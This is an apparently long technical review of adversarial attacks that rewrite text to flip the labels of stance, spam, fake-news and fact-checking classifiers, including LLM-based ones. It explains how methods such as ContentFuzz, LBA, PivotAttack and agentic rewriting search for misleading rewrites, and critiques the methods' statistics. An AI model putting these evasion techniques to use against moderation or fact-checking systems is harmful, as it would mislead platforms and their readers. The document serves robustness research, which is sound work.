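On five datasets for four tasks, including spam and fake news detection, DyDec's success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 47% to 97% and StaDec's from 25% to 92%. Both attacks need only about one query to the target per round, but they make many calls to other models. With GPT-4o, DyDec cost $0.070 per text and StaDec $0.015. Against Llama 3 70B, StaDec did better than DyDec on spam, but Sultana and colleagues found that many of StaDec's rewrites kept only fragments of the message. The similarity check, which also used Llama, had still given those rewrites high scores.

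### Is fuzzing different from heuristic search?

Heuristic search uses an imperfect guide, such as confidence, to explore a space too large to search completely. All the score-based attacks in this table, including ContentFuzz, use heuristic search.

| Attack | What a step changes | What it keeps | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | one word | one text | most important word first, then the largest drop in confidence |
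| GAversary | one word, after combining two texts | a population that it replaces each generation | at random, favouring texts near a flip |
| TREPAT | one phrase | five texts | the largest drops in confidence |
| Rewrite and rollback | about three words | 50 separate copies | combined score, sometimes accepting a worse text |
| ContentFuzz | the whole post | all unused rewrites that scored lower than their seed | lowest confidence first |

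Many fuzzing terms have direct equivalents in text attacks. Yoo and colleagues describe an attack as a goal, constraints, a transformation and a search algorithm. A fuzzer's bug oracle checks the goal, its mutator performs the transformation, and its scheduler is part of the search algorithm. Best-first search is a standard method that always continues from the most promising text in a pool. ContentFuzz doesn't use coverage feedback, the feature that set AFL apart from older fuzzers.

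Still, the fuzzing framework combines some features that the other attacks lack, the first of which is a lasting pool of candidates. TREPAT's beam search permanently discards the sixth-best version, even if none of the five it keeps leads to a successful attack. ContentFuzz can return to such a version many rounds later. This suits a language model, which can always produce another rewrite, whereas a search through a fixed list of synonyms eventually runs out of options.

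In fuzzing, a tester can also adjust seed scheduling and mutation separately. He and colleagues tested both on English tweets with a RoBERTa classifier. Taking the lowest-scoring seed first gave a success rate of 67.0%, compared with 64.5% for a random choice and 62.0% for first-in-first-out. Adjusting the temperature during the run also gave 67.0%, compared with 62.0% for a fixed temperature. No other score-based attack in the table changes how it generates rewrites based on what has worked so far.

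These gains are modest, and they don't show that a fuzzer beats other searches. Half of the successful runs ended within two rounds, when ContentFuzz had done little more than rewrite the best result of its first batch, as a greedy search would. The pool can only make a difference in longer runs. The average successful run took about 15 rounds, so longer runs do occur, but He and colleagues compared only different ways of ordering the pool. A fairer test would follow Yoo and colleagues and give a greedy search, a beam search and a fuzzer the same mutator, similarity checks and number of queries. In the HowNet test on film reviews, keeping eight versions instead of one raised success by only 2.6 points and tripled the number of queries, so a large advantage for the pool would be surprising.

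## What did the stance-detection experiments find?

ContentFuzz changed the predicted stance of 41% to 91% of the posts that the classifier had labelled correctly, depending on the classifier and dataset. It also flipped more labels than two older attacks. These results are good evidence that a language model's rewrites can often mislead a stance classifier, but much weaker evidence about which parts of the loop produce this effect.

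### Datasets and classifiers

He and colleagues used three collections of posts that experts had labelled as in favour of, against or neutral on a given topic. Sem16 contains English tweets on six topics, including atheism and the feminist movement. VAST contains English comments on 304 topics from a debate section of the New York Times. C-STANCE-A contains Chinese posts on more than 48,000 topics from the social network Weibo.

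He and colleagues tested four classifiers on each collection. The first two, BERT and RoBERTa, had extra training on posts from the same collection, with Chinese versions of both for Weibo. The third was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which received instructions but no examples or extra training. The fourth, COLA, gives a language model several expert roles and combines their analyses into one label. They ran COLA on the same Gemini model and tested it on a sample of 100 posts because it was so slow.

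ContentFuzz also used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to generate its rewrites. Half of the results therefore come from a model classifying its own paraphrases, which might make flips easier or harder to find. A test with a second rewriting model would have shown whether it does.

### Success rates

The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the original posts and ContentFuzz's success rate.

| Classifier | Tweets: accuracy | Success | News comments: accuracy | Success | Weibo: accuracy | Success |
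|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62% | 56.3% | 70% | 88.3% | 76% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa | 65% | 67.0% | 74% | 70.8% | 78% | 87.9% |
| Gemini, prompted | 58% | 77.3% | 57% | 65.5% | 52% | 73.7% |
| COLA | 67% | 48.0% | 41% | 41.0% | 49% | 75.0% |

One of the flipped comments argues that 3D printing won't replace ordinary manufacturing, because it is slow and works with few materials. The rewrite makes the same argument in smoother language, and BERT changed its label from "against" to "favor" with a confidence score of 0.76.

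The classifiers made many mistakes even before the rewriting. With three labels, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and COLA reached only 41% on the news comments. ContentFuzz can therefore have a low success rate even against a poor classifier. On the news comments, it flipped a smaller share of Gemini's correct labels than of RoBERTa's, but Gemini had fewer correct labels to begin with. If the accuracy figures apply to the same posts, Gemini would still label about 20% of all comments correctly after the attack, compared with 22% for RoBERTa. For BERT on Weibo, the share of correct labels drops from 76% to about 7%.

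In He and colleagues' figures, COLA was harder to flip than the prompted Gemini model on both English datasets, by 29 percentage points on the tweets and 24 on the comments. These results don't support their conclusion that Gemini was the most robust of the four models. Gemini was the easiest of the four to flip on the tweets and the hardest only on Weibo, where it led COLA by 1.3 points. COLA's rates are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 posts per dataset, and a sample of that size has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. The Weibo gap is therefore too small to be meaningful, while COLA's leads on the English datasets are too large to be chance.

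Averaged over the three datasets, the success rate was 79% for BERT, 75% for RoBERTa, 72% for Gemini and 55% for COLA. Each classifier got different posts right, so the averages cover different sets of posts, and the prompted model's slight advantage over the two trained ones may not reflect a real difference.

The instruction to choose "neutral" whenever the stance was unclear may also have affected Gemini's results, since making a post slightly vaguer could be enough to flip its label. In one published example, the label for a comment that called for dissolving NATO changed from "against" to "neutral" after 13 rounds, although the rewrite still called for dissolving it.

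COLA's labels for the tweets may have been hard to flip because COLA barely responded to the text. Its accuracy on the tweets was 67%, but its F1 score was only 0.29. For each label, F1 combines the share of posts given the label that deserve it with the share of posts deserving the label that receive it. A classifier that gave every tweet the same label and was right 67% of the time would have an F1 of 0.80 for that label and 0 for the other two, or 0.27 on average. If the published score is also an average over labels, COLA probably gave nearly all the tweets the same label.

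### How to compare fuzzers

Software testers have learned that comparisons between fuzzers can easily mislead. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) examined 32 papers and found problems in the experiments of every one. Most of the papers didn't report how many times each fuzzer was run, which probably means it was run only once.

A single run can favor the wrong fuzzer, because fuzzers make random choices. Klees and colleagues compared AFL with a modified version, AFLFast, on a small program called nm. One run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800. Over 30 runs of each, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. On another program, AFLFast's median was 51 crashes and AFL's was 39, but the difference could still have been due to chance, even with 30 runs of 24 hours each.

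They advise comparing a new fuzzer with a sensible baseline, running both many times, and applying a statistical test to the difference. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) describes a framework for such comparisons, which gives every fuzzer one processor core and by default runs each experiment 30 times for up to 24 hours.

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 later papers and found that 63% still used no statistical test. They recommend at least ten runs, and far more if the new fuzzer is only slightly better. With three runs of each fuzzer, the most common test can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if every run of one beats every run of the other. They also recommend giving all fuzzers the same resources and running the new fuzzer with and without each new component.

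For text classifiers, the natural equivalent of equal computing time is an equal number of queries. A test on 200 posts already provides some repetition, because its 200 separate searches average out some of the random variation. Running the whole test again would show how much variation remains.

### Comparison with two older attacks

He and colleagues compared ContentFuzz with Reinforce-Attack and with BERT-Attack, which replaces important words with BERT's suggestions. BERT was also the target classifier. Reinforce-Attack, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes lead to a high reward. The reward is higher for rewrites that stay close to the original and need few queries.

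| Dataset | BERT-Attack | Reinforce-Attack | ContentFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 37.1% | 17.7% | 56.3% |
| News comments | 67.9% | 19.1% | 88.3% |
| Weibo | not tested | 0.3% | 91.0% |

ContentFuzz beat BERT-Attack by about 20 percentage points on both English datasets. He and colleagues describe this as a 51% relative improvement, but that figure is for the tweets, and the improvement for the news comments is 30%.

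The results for Reinforce-Attack are hard to interpret. Its creators didn't release their code, so He and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. According to He and colleagues' summary, the original had a success rate comparable to BERT-Attack's, but their version reached less than half of BERT-Attack's rate on the tweets and less than a third on the comments. The method may be poorly suited to stance detection, or the new version may be weaker than the original. The 0.3% success rate on Weibo seems more likely to mean that the method doesn't work on Chinese text than that the classifier resists it.

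The comparison with BERT-Attack is more informative because He and colleagues ran its official code, but they don't report how many queries any of the three attacks used. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) presents a low number of queries as one of the method's advantages, and the attack ends when it runs out of replacements. ContentFuzz can keep requesting new rewrites, for up to 1,500 queries in a run of 300 rounds.

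ContentFuzz may not have needed that many queries to outperform BERT-Attack. In a separate test on 200 tweets with RoBERTa, half of its successful runs ended within two rounds, or at most ten queries. Those runs alone covered about a third of the tweets, close to BERT-Attack's 37.1% success rate against BERT with no stated query limit. The comparison is rough because the target classifiers differ, but much of ContentFuzz's advantage may come from rewriting whole texts, and a simpler search might keep most of it. A test with equal query limits would show whether it does.

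The attacks also differed in how much they could change a post. BERT-Attack replaces individual words and tries to change as few as possible, while ContentFuzz can rephrase an entire post and never rejects a rewrite for differing too much from the original. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* points out that a success rate means little without a limit on how much an attack may change, and that it doesn't account for the number of queries. By an automatic measure, ContentFuzz's rewrites were less similar to the originals than BERT-Attack's on both English datasets, and less similar than Reinforce-Attack's on all three datasets. A shared similarity threshold would probably have narrowed ContentFuzz's lead.

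Word replacement isn't necessarily safer, since *BERT-ATTACK* acknowledges that some of BERT's suggestions are antonyms or unrelated words. Both attacks can therefore flip predictions by changing the text's meaning, and a fair comparison would have to exclude those flips from both attacks' results.

*StanceAttack* (Zhao and Caragea, 2026) is a closer competitor, which uses ChatGPT to rewrite texts for the same task. Zhao and Caragea report higher success rates and fewer retries on two datasets than older attacks achieved. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the same conference volume as ContentFuzz, and He and colleagues don't compare the two.

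### Changing the scheduler and the temperature

To test separate parts of ContentFuzz, He and colleagues ran five versions on 200 tweets, with RoBERTa as the target classifier and a limit of 300 rounds. The round counts in the table cover only successful runs.

| Next seed | Temperature | Success rate | Median rounds | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score first | adjusted | 67.0% | 2 | 15.3 |
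| Lowest score first | fixed at 1.0 | 62.0% | 2 | 16.7 |
| Weighted choice | adjusted | 66.5% | 2 | 16.0 |
| Random choice | adjusted | 64.5% | 3 | 18.3 |
| First-in-first-out | adjusted | 62.0% | 3 | 22.8 |

All five rates are multiples of half a percent, which is consistent with a total of 200 tweets. If so, the best rule and weighted choice differ by one tweet, and the largest difference in the table is ten tweets.

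With *n* tweets and a success rate *p*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a rate of 62% on 200 tweets, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. If two versions ran on different tweets, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be about 4.8 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. Detecting a true gap of that size four times out of five would take roughly 1,400 tweets per version.

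The versions probably all ran on the same 200 tweets, which makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on results that He and colleagues don't report. Suppose adjusting the temperature flipped every tweet that the fixed temperature flipped, plus ten more. Chance would produce a result this one-sided only about once in 500 tests. Now suppose the adjusted temperature flipped 30 tweets that the fixed one missed, and the fixed one flipped 20 that the adjusted one missed. The gap is still ten tweets, but chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

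Disagreement of the second kind is plausible, because the mutator samples its words at random. Running one version twice would show how many tweets change from success to failure without changing the program. He et al. report one result for each version and no repeated runs.

The two comparisons also appear to share a single run, because the best version in both, lowest score first with an adjusted temperature, has identical figures. If that run did well by chance, it exaggerated the benefits of both the scheduler and the temperature rule.

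The number of rounds doesn't distinguish the versions any better. A few very long runs pull the means far above the medians. For the best version, the standard deviation was 36.9 rounds, so its mean has a standard error of about 3. The largest gap, 7.5 rounds between the best version and first-in-first-out, is only 1.4 times its standard error. He and colleagues also say weighted choice had the lowest standard deviation, but in their figures it was 38.1, compared with 35.5 for plain random choice.

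The mean of 15.3 rounds, or at most 77 queries, covers only successful runs, so it understates how many queries the search used. A third of the runs failed, and each of those could use up to 1,500 queries. If they all reached that limit, the average over all 200 tweets would be about 550 queries. The true average is lower if some pools ran empty early. Leaving out the failures can also distort comparisons, because a version that flips a few difficult tweets after hundreds of rounds will have a higher mean than one that fails on them.

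None of the tested changes seems to have made a large difference. Taking the lowest score first may be slightly better than a simple queue, and adjusting the temperature may be slightly better than leaving it at 1.0, but either gain could be close to zero.

### A loop without the score

All five versions used the confidence score to decide which rewrites to keep. Even first-in-first-out, which He and colleagues treat as having no scheduling, discarded every rewrite that didn't score lower than its seed. The scheduling tests therefore measured how much it helps to use the score again to choose among rewrites that had passed this check, but not how much the check itself helps.

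A version without the score would keep every rewrite that left the label unchanged and pick the next seed at random. A simpler baseline would request up to 1,500 separate paraphrases of the original post and stop at the first one that flips the label. This baseline has no pool, so comparing the two would also show whether building on earlier rewrites helps.

Experiments on ordinary software show why such baselines are worthwhile. Klees and colleagues ran AFL on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, with and without coverage feedback. Starting from an empty file, AFL found a median of 382.5 crashing inputs with feedback and none without. Starting from a valid video, it found 102 with feedback and 5,000 without. One bug can cause many crashing inputs, so these aren't counts of separate bugs, but the feedback clearly helped in the first case and hurt in the second. Confidence feedback could likewise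 help with some posts and waste queries on others.

Some research on text attacks does include a baseline of this kind. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) compares an attacker trained with reinforcement learning with an untrained one, on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training improved the results there.

### Transfer to other classifiers

A writer would probably have to search with a substitute for the platform's classifier, so ContentFuzz's practical use depends on whether a text that misleads one classifier also misleads another (transfer). To test this, He and colleagues gave the rewrites that had succeeded against each classifier to the other three.

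Rewrites transferred best between BERT and RoBERTa, which have similar designs and were trained on the same posts. Rewrites from other classifiers affected the prompted Gemini model less than they affected BERT and RoBERTa. Transfer to COLA was very low on the tweets but fairly high on the news comments and Weibo posts. He and colleagues attribute this to COLA's expert roles, which its designers wrote for the six topics in the tweets.

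However, they measured transfer as 1 minus the second classifier's accuracy on the rewrites, which counts every wrong label, including those on posts it would have got wrong anyway. For example, if the second classifier mislabels 59 of 100 original posts and 65 of the rewrites, the transfer rate is 65%, although rewriting added only six errors.

This may account for most of the pattern with COLA. Before any rewriting, COLA mislabelled 33% of the tweets, 59% of the news comments and 51% of the Weibo posts, so it would show low "transfer" on the tweets and high "transfer" on the other two even if the rewrites had no effect. The correction wouldn't be exact, because the rewrites come from posts that another classifier had labelled correctly, and those may be easier than average. A better measure would be limited to posts that both classifiers originally labelled correctly, and would give the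 share that the second one mislabels after rewriting.

The result for Gemini is more convincing, because the flaw in the measure puts Gemini at a disadvantage. Gemini made more mistakes on the original posts than BERT and RoBERTa did, so it would have looked worse if the rewrites had had no effect on any of the three. The result is consistent with ContentFuzz's high success rate on the tweets, where it searched against Gemini directly. A classifier can resist rewrites found with a different model and still be easy to mislead when the search can use its own scores.

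He and colleagues did not test a live platform, and even a corrected transfer rate would be only a rough guide to one. BERT and RoBERTa, the closest match among their classifiers, had the advantage of training on the same labelled posts. A platform's classifier would probably have been trained on different data, and an outsider might not know which substitute resembles it.

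## How much does a confidence score add over a final label?

A confidence score helps most when flipping the label takes several changes and each one lowers the score a little. When a single rewrite is often enough, a tester who sees only labels succeeds just as quickly. In two studies that compared scores with labels using similar edits, scores raised success rates by about 2 to 16 percentage points. In a third study, label-only attacks flipped far more labels than score-based attacks, mainly because the label-only attacks could change more of the text.

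### When partial progress helps

Suppose a flip needs three changes to a text, and a random attempt gets any one of them right one time in ten. A search that sees only the label has to get all three right in the same rewrite, which takes about 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tries. If each correct change lowers the confidence score, the search can keep the first one after about 10 tries and then look for the next, so it needs about 30 tries in all. With *k* changes and a chance *p* of finding each, the two searches need about

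(1/*p*)^*k* tries without partial feedback and *k*/*p* tries with it.

When *k* is 1, the two formulas give the same number and the score adds nothing, because the only change that lowers the score also flips the label. The score also adds little if a language model's rewrites often succeed at the first attempt. If each rewrite has a 30% chance of flipping the label, a search needs about 3.3 queries on average, with or without the score. Many posts may be this easy, since half of ContentFuzz's successful runs on tweets ended within two rounds.

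The saving also depends on the score responding to each change separately. If the first two changes don't affect the score until the third is in place, a search that keeps only improvements will discard them.

### Starting from a text that has already flipped

Score-based attacks such as TextFooler start from the original text and move towards the boundary where the label changes. Most label-only attacks get partial feedback by searching in the opposite direction. They first replace words until the label flips, however much this damages the text, and then restore original words, keeping each restoration if the label stays flipped.

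Suppose a ten-word review's label flips whenever synonyms replace three particular words. A label-only attack can replace all ten words, then test restoring each one, leaving only the three necessary changes. A score-based attack can replace each word alone, then combine the three replacements that lower the score. Both attacks take 11 queries. Trying groups of three at random could take far more, since there are 120 possible groups.

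If queries run out early, the label-only attack is left with a text that flips the label but has too many changes, while the score-based attack is left with one that is close to the original but doesn't flip the label. With few queries, the better attack therefore depends heavily on how much change the tester allows.

### Learning from past flips

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a label-only attack that learns which words matter from the label flips it has already found. It first replaces words with random synonyms until the label flips, then restores some of the original words. After that, it repeatedly picks a changed word, proposes a different synonym, and decides whether to query the classifier with it.

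Part of that decision is the importance of the word's position in the text:

A(*j*) = exp(*f*(*j*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*t*))

Here *f*(*j*) is the number of times position *j* has been among the changes that caused a flip, and the sum runs over all positions in the text. In a three-word text with counts of 3, 1 and 0, the positions have importances of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. LBA multiplies this value by a measure of text quality. Half of that measure depends on how much the number of words that differ from the original has fallen since the start, and the rest depends on similarity in meaning, grammar and fluency. LBA favours proposals that score well on this product but sometimes accepts a worse one. Rejected proposals use no queries.

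The learned importance helps somewhat. On short film reviews, 28.8% of the proposals that LBA sent to the classifier had a flipped label, compared with 21.8% when it judged proposals by quality alone.

Guo and colleagues also ran two score-based attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, with the same number of queries. TextBugger can misspell words as well as replace them. The table gives success rates against BERT for the smallest and largest query budgets.

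| Texts | Queries | Label-only attacks | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 13.7% | 32.6% |
| Short film reviews | 150 | 94.6% | 73.2% | 63.3% |
| News topics | 100 | 78.0% | 16.1% | 23.9% |
| News topics | 300 | 87.7% | 55.9% | 56.8% |
| Yelp reviews | 200 | 97.1% | 32.2% | 38.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 600 | 99.6% | 80.1% | 76.4% |
| Long film reviews | 400 | 87.3% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
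| Long film reviews | 1,000 | 93.3% | 75.0% | 76.1% |

The label-only attacks share one column because LBA and the four older methods all begin with the same random replacements. Their success rate is the share of texts whose label this first step flips. LBA's advantage is that it alters the text less. With 50 queries on short film reviews, it changed 14% of the words, while the older methods changed between 22% and 31%.

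The attacks in the table followed different rules, which may explain why scores appear to be a handicap. The label-only attacks had no limit on the share of words they could change, whereas TextFooler rejects replacements that alter the sentence too much. TextFooler also uses many of its queries to rank words before it replaces any.

Some of the label-only flips may be correct, because the new label fits the new text. GPT-4o assigned the original label to only 66% of the short film reviews that LBA rewrote with 50 queries, compared with 91.5% of the originals. Counting only those 66% would reduce LBA's success rate from 90.7% to about 60%, still well above TextFooler's 13.7%. With 150 queries, a similar correction could eliminate LBA's lead.

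### Building a score out of labels

PivotAttack, the label-only method by Liang and colleagues, doesn't begin by damaging the text. It starts from the original and looks for a pivot set, the smallest group of words that holds the prediction in place. To test a group *S*, it leaves those words alone, hides some of the others at random, and checks whether the label survives. The quantity it estimates is

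*p*_S = the share of such partly hidden texts that keep the original label.

In a film review that reads "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone did not make the label stable enough, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. PivotAttack then replaces the words in this pivot set with near-synonyms.

The estimate of *p*_S is a graded signal, much like a confidence score, but it takes many queries because each one returns only a yes or a no. If the true value is 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of 0.08 after 25 queries. A classifier that returns confidence scores gives a graded value in one query, although the score measures something slightly different. PivotAttack saves queries by concentrating them on the groups of words that are hardest to tell apart. This technique comes from research on multi-armed bandits, the problem of choosing among options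 with unknown payoffs.

With 100 queries, PivotAttack changed BERT's label on 9.7% of Yelp reviews and 47.5% of short film reviews. Against the language model Qwen2.5, fine-tuned for the task, the rates were 3.9% and 32.1%. Finding the pivot set accounts for only a small part of this success. On an older type of neural network, replacing the pivot set with random words lowered the success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on the film reviews.

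These rates are far below LBA's, but the two studies can't have applied the same limits. Both tested an older label-only attack, LeapAttack, against BERT on the same film-review dataset with 100 queries. It succeeded on 93.6% of texts in Guo and colleagues' study, changing 17% of the words on average, and on 37.6% in Liang and colleagues' study, changing 5%. The studies may differ in other ways, but a stricter limit on changes probably explains most of the gap. A success rate from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for another, even when the attack, dataset and number of queries match.

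### Running several label-only attacks in turn

Different label-only attacks succeed on different texts, so *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three of them in a fixed order. Each attack starts from the original text and can use whatever queries the earlier ones have left. Seven attacks can form 210 such sequences. Chen and colleagues searched among these using 100 film reviews with BERT as the target, then applied the chosen sequence unchanged to other datasets and classifiers.

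OASIS had 1,000 queries per text and could change at most 10% of the words. Its success rate ranged from 36.8% for news topics to 89.3% for Yelp reviews, on two different classifiers. Against the specially trained Qwen2.5, it flipped the labels of 42.0% of short film reviews, while the best single attack flipped 37.5%. On Yahoo questions, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues also tested a sequence of the three attacks that had done best individually. It flipped 49.5% of the Yahoo questions, although its first attack, HQA-Attack, had flipped 55.8% on its own. Adding two attacks after the first should not lower the success rate, because the first can use the whole budget. Either the settings differed or the results vary by several points between runs, so small differences between sequences mean little.

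OASIS shows that a failed search is weak evidence that a text resists attack. A different label-only method may flip its label with the remaining queries.

### Keeping the rewrites fixed and changing the feedback

*Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) is the most direct test of feedback. It compares different kinds of feedback on each of three methods for generating whole new sentences. The first turns a sentence into a list of numbers, shifts those numbers slightly, and turns the result back into text. The second uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce realistic examples by trying to fool another. The third paraphrases the sentence.

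With no feedback, the attack simply uses a rewrite. With labels, it keeps trying until the label flips. With scores, it can choose the rewrite that gives the original label the lowest probability. The first generator also allows a fuller use of scores, in which the attack tries to reduce

*L* = max(0, log P(original label) − log P(most likely other label))

This is a margin like the one described earlier, but between log probabilities, and it reaches zero when the label is about to flip. In each round, the attack draws and tests 20 random shifts, then moves the centre of the next draw toward those that reduce *L* most. It runs for up to 50 rounds, or 1,000 queries.

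| Generator | Feedback | News topics | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted numbers | none | 69.1% | 40.1% |
| Shifted numbers | labels | 75.4% | 45.9% |
| Shifted numbers | lowest score | 77.3% | 52.3% |
| Shifted numbers | scores guide each round | 81.2% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial network | none | 62.9% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial network | labels | 70.2% | 44.6% |
| Adversarial network | lowest score | 73.1% | 57.4% |
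| Paraphrases | none | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| Paraphrases | labels | 68.1% | 42.9% |
| Paraphrases | lowest score | 75.2% | 54.7% |

All these results are for BERT. Scores beat labels in every case, by 2 to 7 points on news topics and by 6 to 16 points on long film reviews. The larger gains on long reviews fit the argument about partial progress, because a long text has more words supporting its label and probably needs more changes.

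However, choosing the rewrite with the lowest score should not help if both versions test the same rewrites. The film reviews have only two labels, so if any rewrite in a batch flips the label, the one with the lowest score for the original label must flip it too. Checking only the labels would therefore find a flip in the same batches. The version that uses scores must have tested more rewrites, tested different ones, or built on its earlier results. Moraffah and Liu give a query limit for their own attack but not for the others, so part of the apparent gain may come from extra queries.

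Label-only paraphrasing did better in the study's main comparison than in the test above, succeeding on 71.3% rather than 68.1% of news items and 49.8% rather than 42.9% of film reviews. With the higher figures, the gain from adding confidence scores falls from 7.1 to 3.9 points on news and from 11.8 to 4.9 points on film reviews.

The guided search is better evidence because it uses scores to decide which rewrites to generate next. It beat labels by 16 points on film reviews. The variation in the paraphrasing results is too small to explain that lead, but an unequal number of queries could.

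A cleaner design appears in Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*. Their attack assigns a probability to every possible replacement for every word, draws 100 altered texts, and raises the probabilities of the replacements that appear in the best ones. The same search and the same replacements work with either kind of feedback. Each text's value is its similarity to the original multiplied by *m*, where

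- **with scores**, *m* = 1 − P(correct label), up to a maximum of 1 − 1/*K* for *K* labels
- **with labels only**, *m* = 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise.

If none of the first 100 texts flips the label, the second rule gives every text a value of zero, and the search has no basis for favouring some replacements over others. Under the first rule, which uses scores, a text that lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.80 counts as better than one that leaves it unchanged. The cap in the first rule also stops the search from pursuing lower scores once the label must have flipped, because further changes could damage the text for no benefit.

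### Asking a model how confident it is

A tester can sometimes get a substitute for the score by asking the target language model to state its confidence. Formento and colleagues do this with two calls per text, first asking the model for several guesses at the label and then asking it to rate its confidence in each guess on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest".

They combine the answers with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one parameter *α* for each label, and the average probability of label *c* is

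μ(*c*) = *α*(*c*) / Σ *α*(*j*)

Each guess adds to the parameter of its label, from 1 for a rating of "Lowest" to 5 for "Highest". Suppose a model guesses "positive" three times, with ratings worth 4, 3 and 4, and "negative" once, with a rating worth 2. Ignoring some small starting values, the totals are 11 and 2, so the score for "positive" is 11/13, or 0.85. If a rewrite changes the totals to 8 and 3, the score drops to 0.73.

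The attack chooses up to five words at random, tries synonyms for each, and keeps a replacement if the stated confidence drops. The table compares its success rate with those of two label-only attacks that also replace words with synonyms.

| Model and task | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, news topics | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
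| Llama 3 8B, yes-or-no questions | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B, film reviews | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral 7B, news topics | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B, yes-or-no questions | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

The attack using stated confidence did best in all six tests, beating the better label-only attack by 1.9 to 16.0 points. Its successful runs also took fewer queries. For film reviews on Llama 3, they averaged 26 queries, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer.

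Those counts may understate the number of calls, because it isn't clear whether a query covers one call or both. If it covers both, the 26 queries are 51 calls, still fewer than SSPAttack's 83. But on yes-or-no questions, the 11 queries would be 22 calls, slightly more than SSPAttack's 20, assuming a label-only attack can skip the second call.

More detailed ratings seem to help. When Formento and colleagues asked Llama 3 for one guess and a single number between 0 and 1, the success rate fell from 19.7% to 16.7% on film reviews and from 45.7% to 25.9% on the questions. They suggest that small improvements don't show up in the simpler signal because it has fewer distinct levels. They also considered asking for the label 20 times and using the share of each answer as a score. This was about as well calibrated, but it needs 20 calls for every rewrite.

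The comparison with label-only attacks still mixes the effect of the feedback with the effect of the starting point. TextHoaxer and SSPAttack start from a damaged text and restore it, while the confidence-guided attack starts from the original. The study also required every successful rewrite to stay fairly similar to the original, which suits an attack that makes one small change at a time. A label-only version that changed the same words in the same order would have isolated the effect of the feedback.

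The attacks also seem to have made different numbers of queries before stopping. On film reviews with Llama 3, SSPAttack averaged 11 queries over all texts but 83 over its successful runs. If both averages cover the same set of texts, its failed runs stopped after about 3 queries, compared with about 21 for the confidence-guided attack. More attempts at the initial damage might have raised SSPAttack's success rate.

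Stated confidence also helped against a larger model, GPT-4o. Compared with SSPAttack, it raised the success rate from 5.3% to 14.6% on film reviews, from 1.1% to 9.2% on news topics and from 20.0% to 29.7% on the questions. Each of these tests appears to have used only 100 texts, and the same doubts about search direction apply.

### Rewriting with ten yes-or-no answers

Label-only attacks can also use a language model to rewrite whole sentences. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, tested this on systems that search for evidence and then judge a political claim true or false. The attacker sees only the verdict and has ten queries per claim, the same number that ContentFuzz uses in two rounds.

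One language model rewrites the claim, and automatic checks test whether the rewrite is fluent and keeps the original meaning. If the attempt fails, a second language model uses the results so far to revise the first model's instructions. The table gives the success rates with and without these revisions for three modern systems.

| Fact-checking system | Same instructions each time | Revised after each attempt, using all past results | Gain |
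|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 35.92% | 40.34% | 4.42 points |
| ICL | 20.11% | 30.35% | 10.24 points |
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 19.95% | 5.40 points |

The ContentFuzz experiments had no baseline of separate paraphrases, but the version with unchanging instructions is close to one. It reached 66% to 89% of the full method's success rate without building on earlier attempts. Against ClaimBuster, an older system that matches keywords, it flipped 95% of claims, so revisions could add at most about 5 percentage points.

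The revisions don't measure the value of a confidence score, because when a rewrite leaves the verdict unchanged, the second model gets no information about how close the rewrite came to changing it. The model does receive the rewrite's results on the meaning and fluency checks, so some of the gain may come from rewrites passing those checks more often.

Some claims were much easier to flip than others. The full method reached 60% to 75% of its final successes within four attempts. If every claim had the same chance of flipping at each attempt, four attempts would have produced only about 43% to 46% of the successes on the three modern systems. Many claims flipped almost immediately, and a score could help only with the rest.

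Bethany and colleagues also ran four attacks that use scores to change words or characters, including TextFooler. None flipped more than 3.90% of the claims on the modern systems. These systems return no scores, so the attacks took theirs from a substitute, a RoBERTa classifier trained on similar claims. The result mainly shows that rewrites found with that classifier rarely transfer to a fact-checking system that searches the web, not that scores are useless.

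If the ten-query budget applied to the substitute, it was another handicap. The claims averaged 103 characters, or roughly 17 words, so an attack like TextFooler would run out of queries before it had ranked all the words in a typical claim.

Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, but they argue that whole-sentence rewriting explains most of the gap because it did well even without the revisions. That version still queried the real system directly, so it had the same access advantage as the full method. Separating the effect of rewriting from the effect of access would require running the rewriting attack on the substitute, or the word-level attacks on a target that returns scores.

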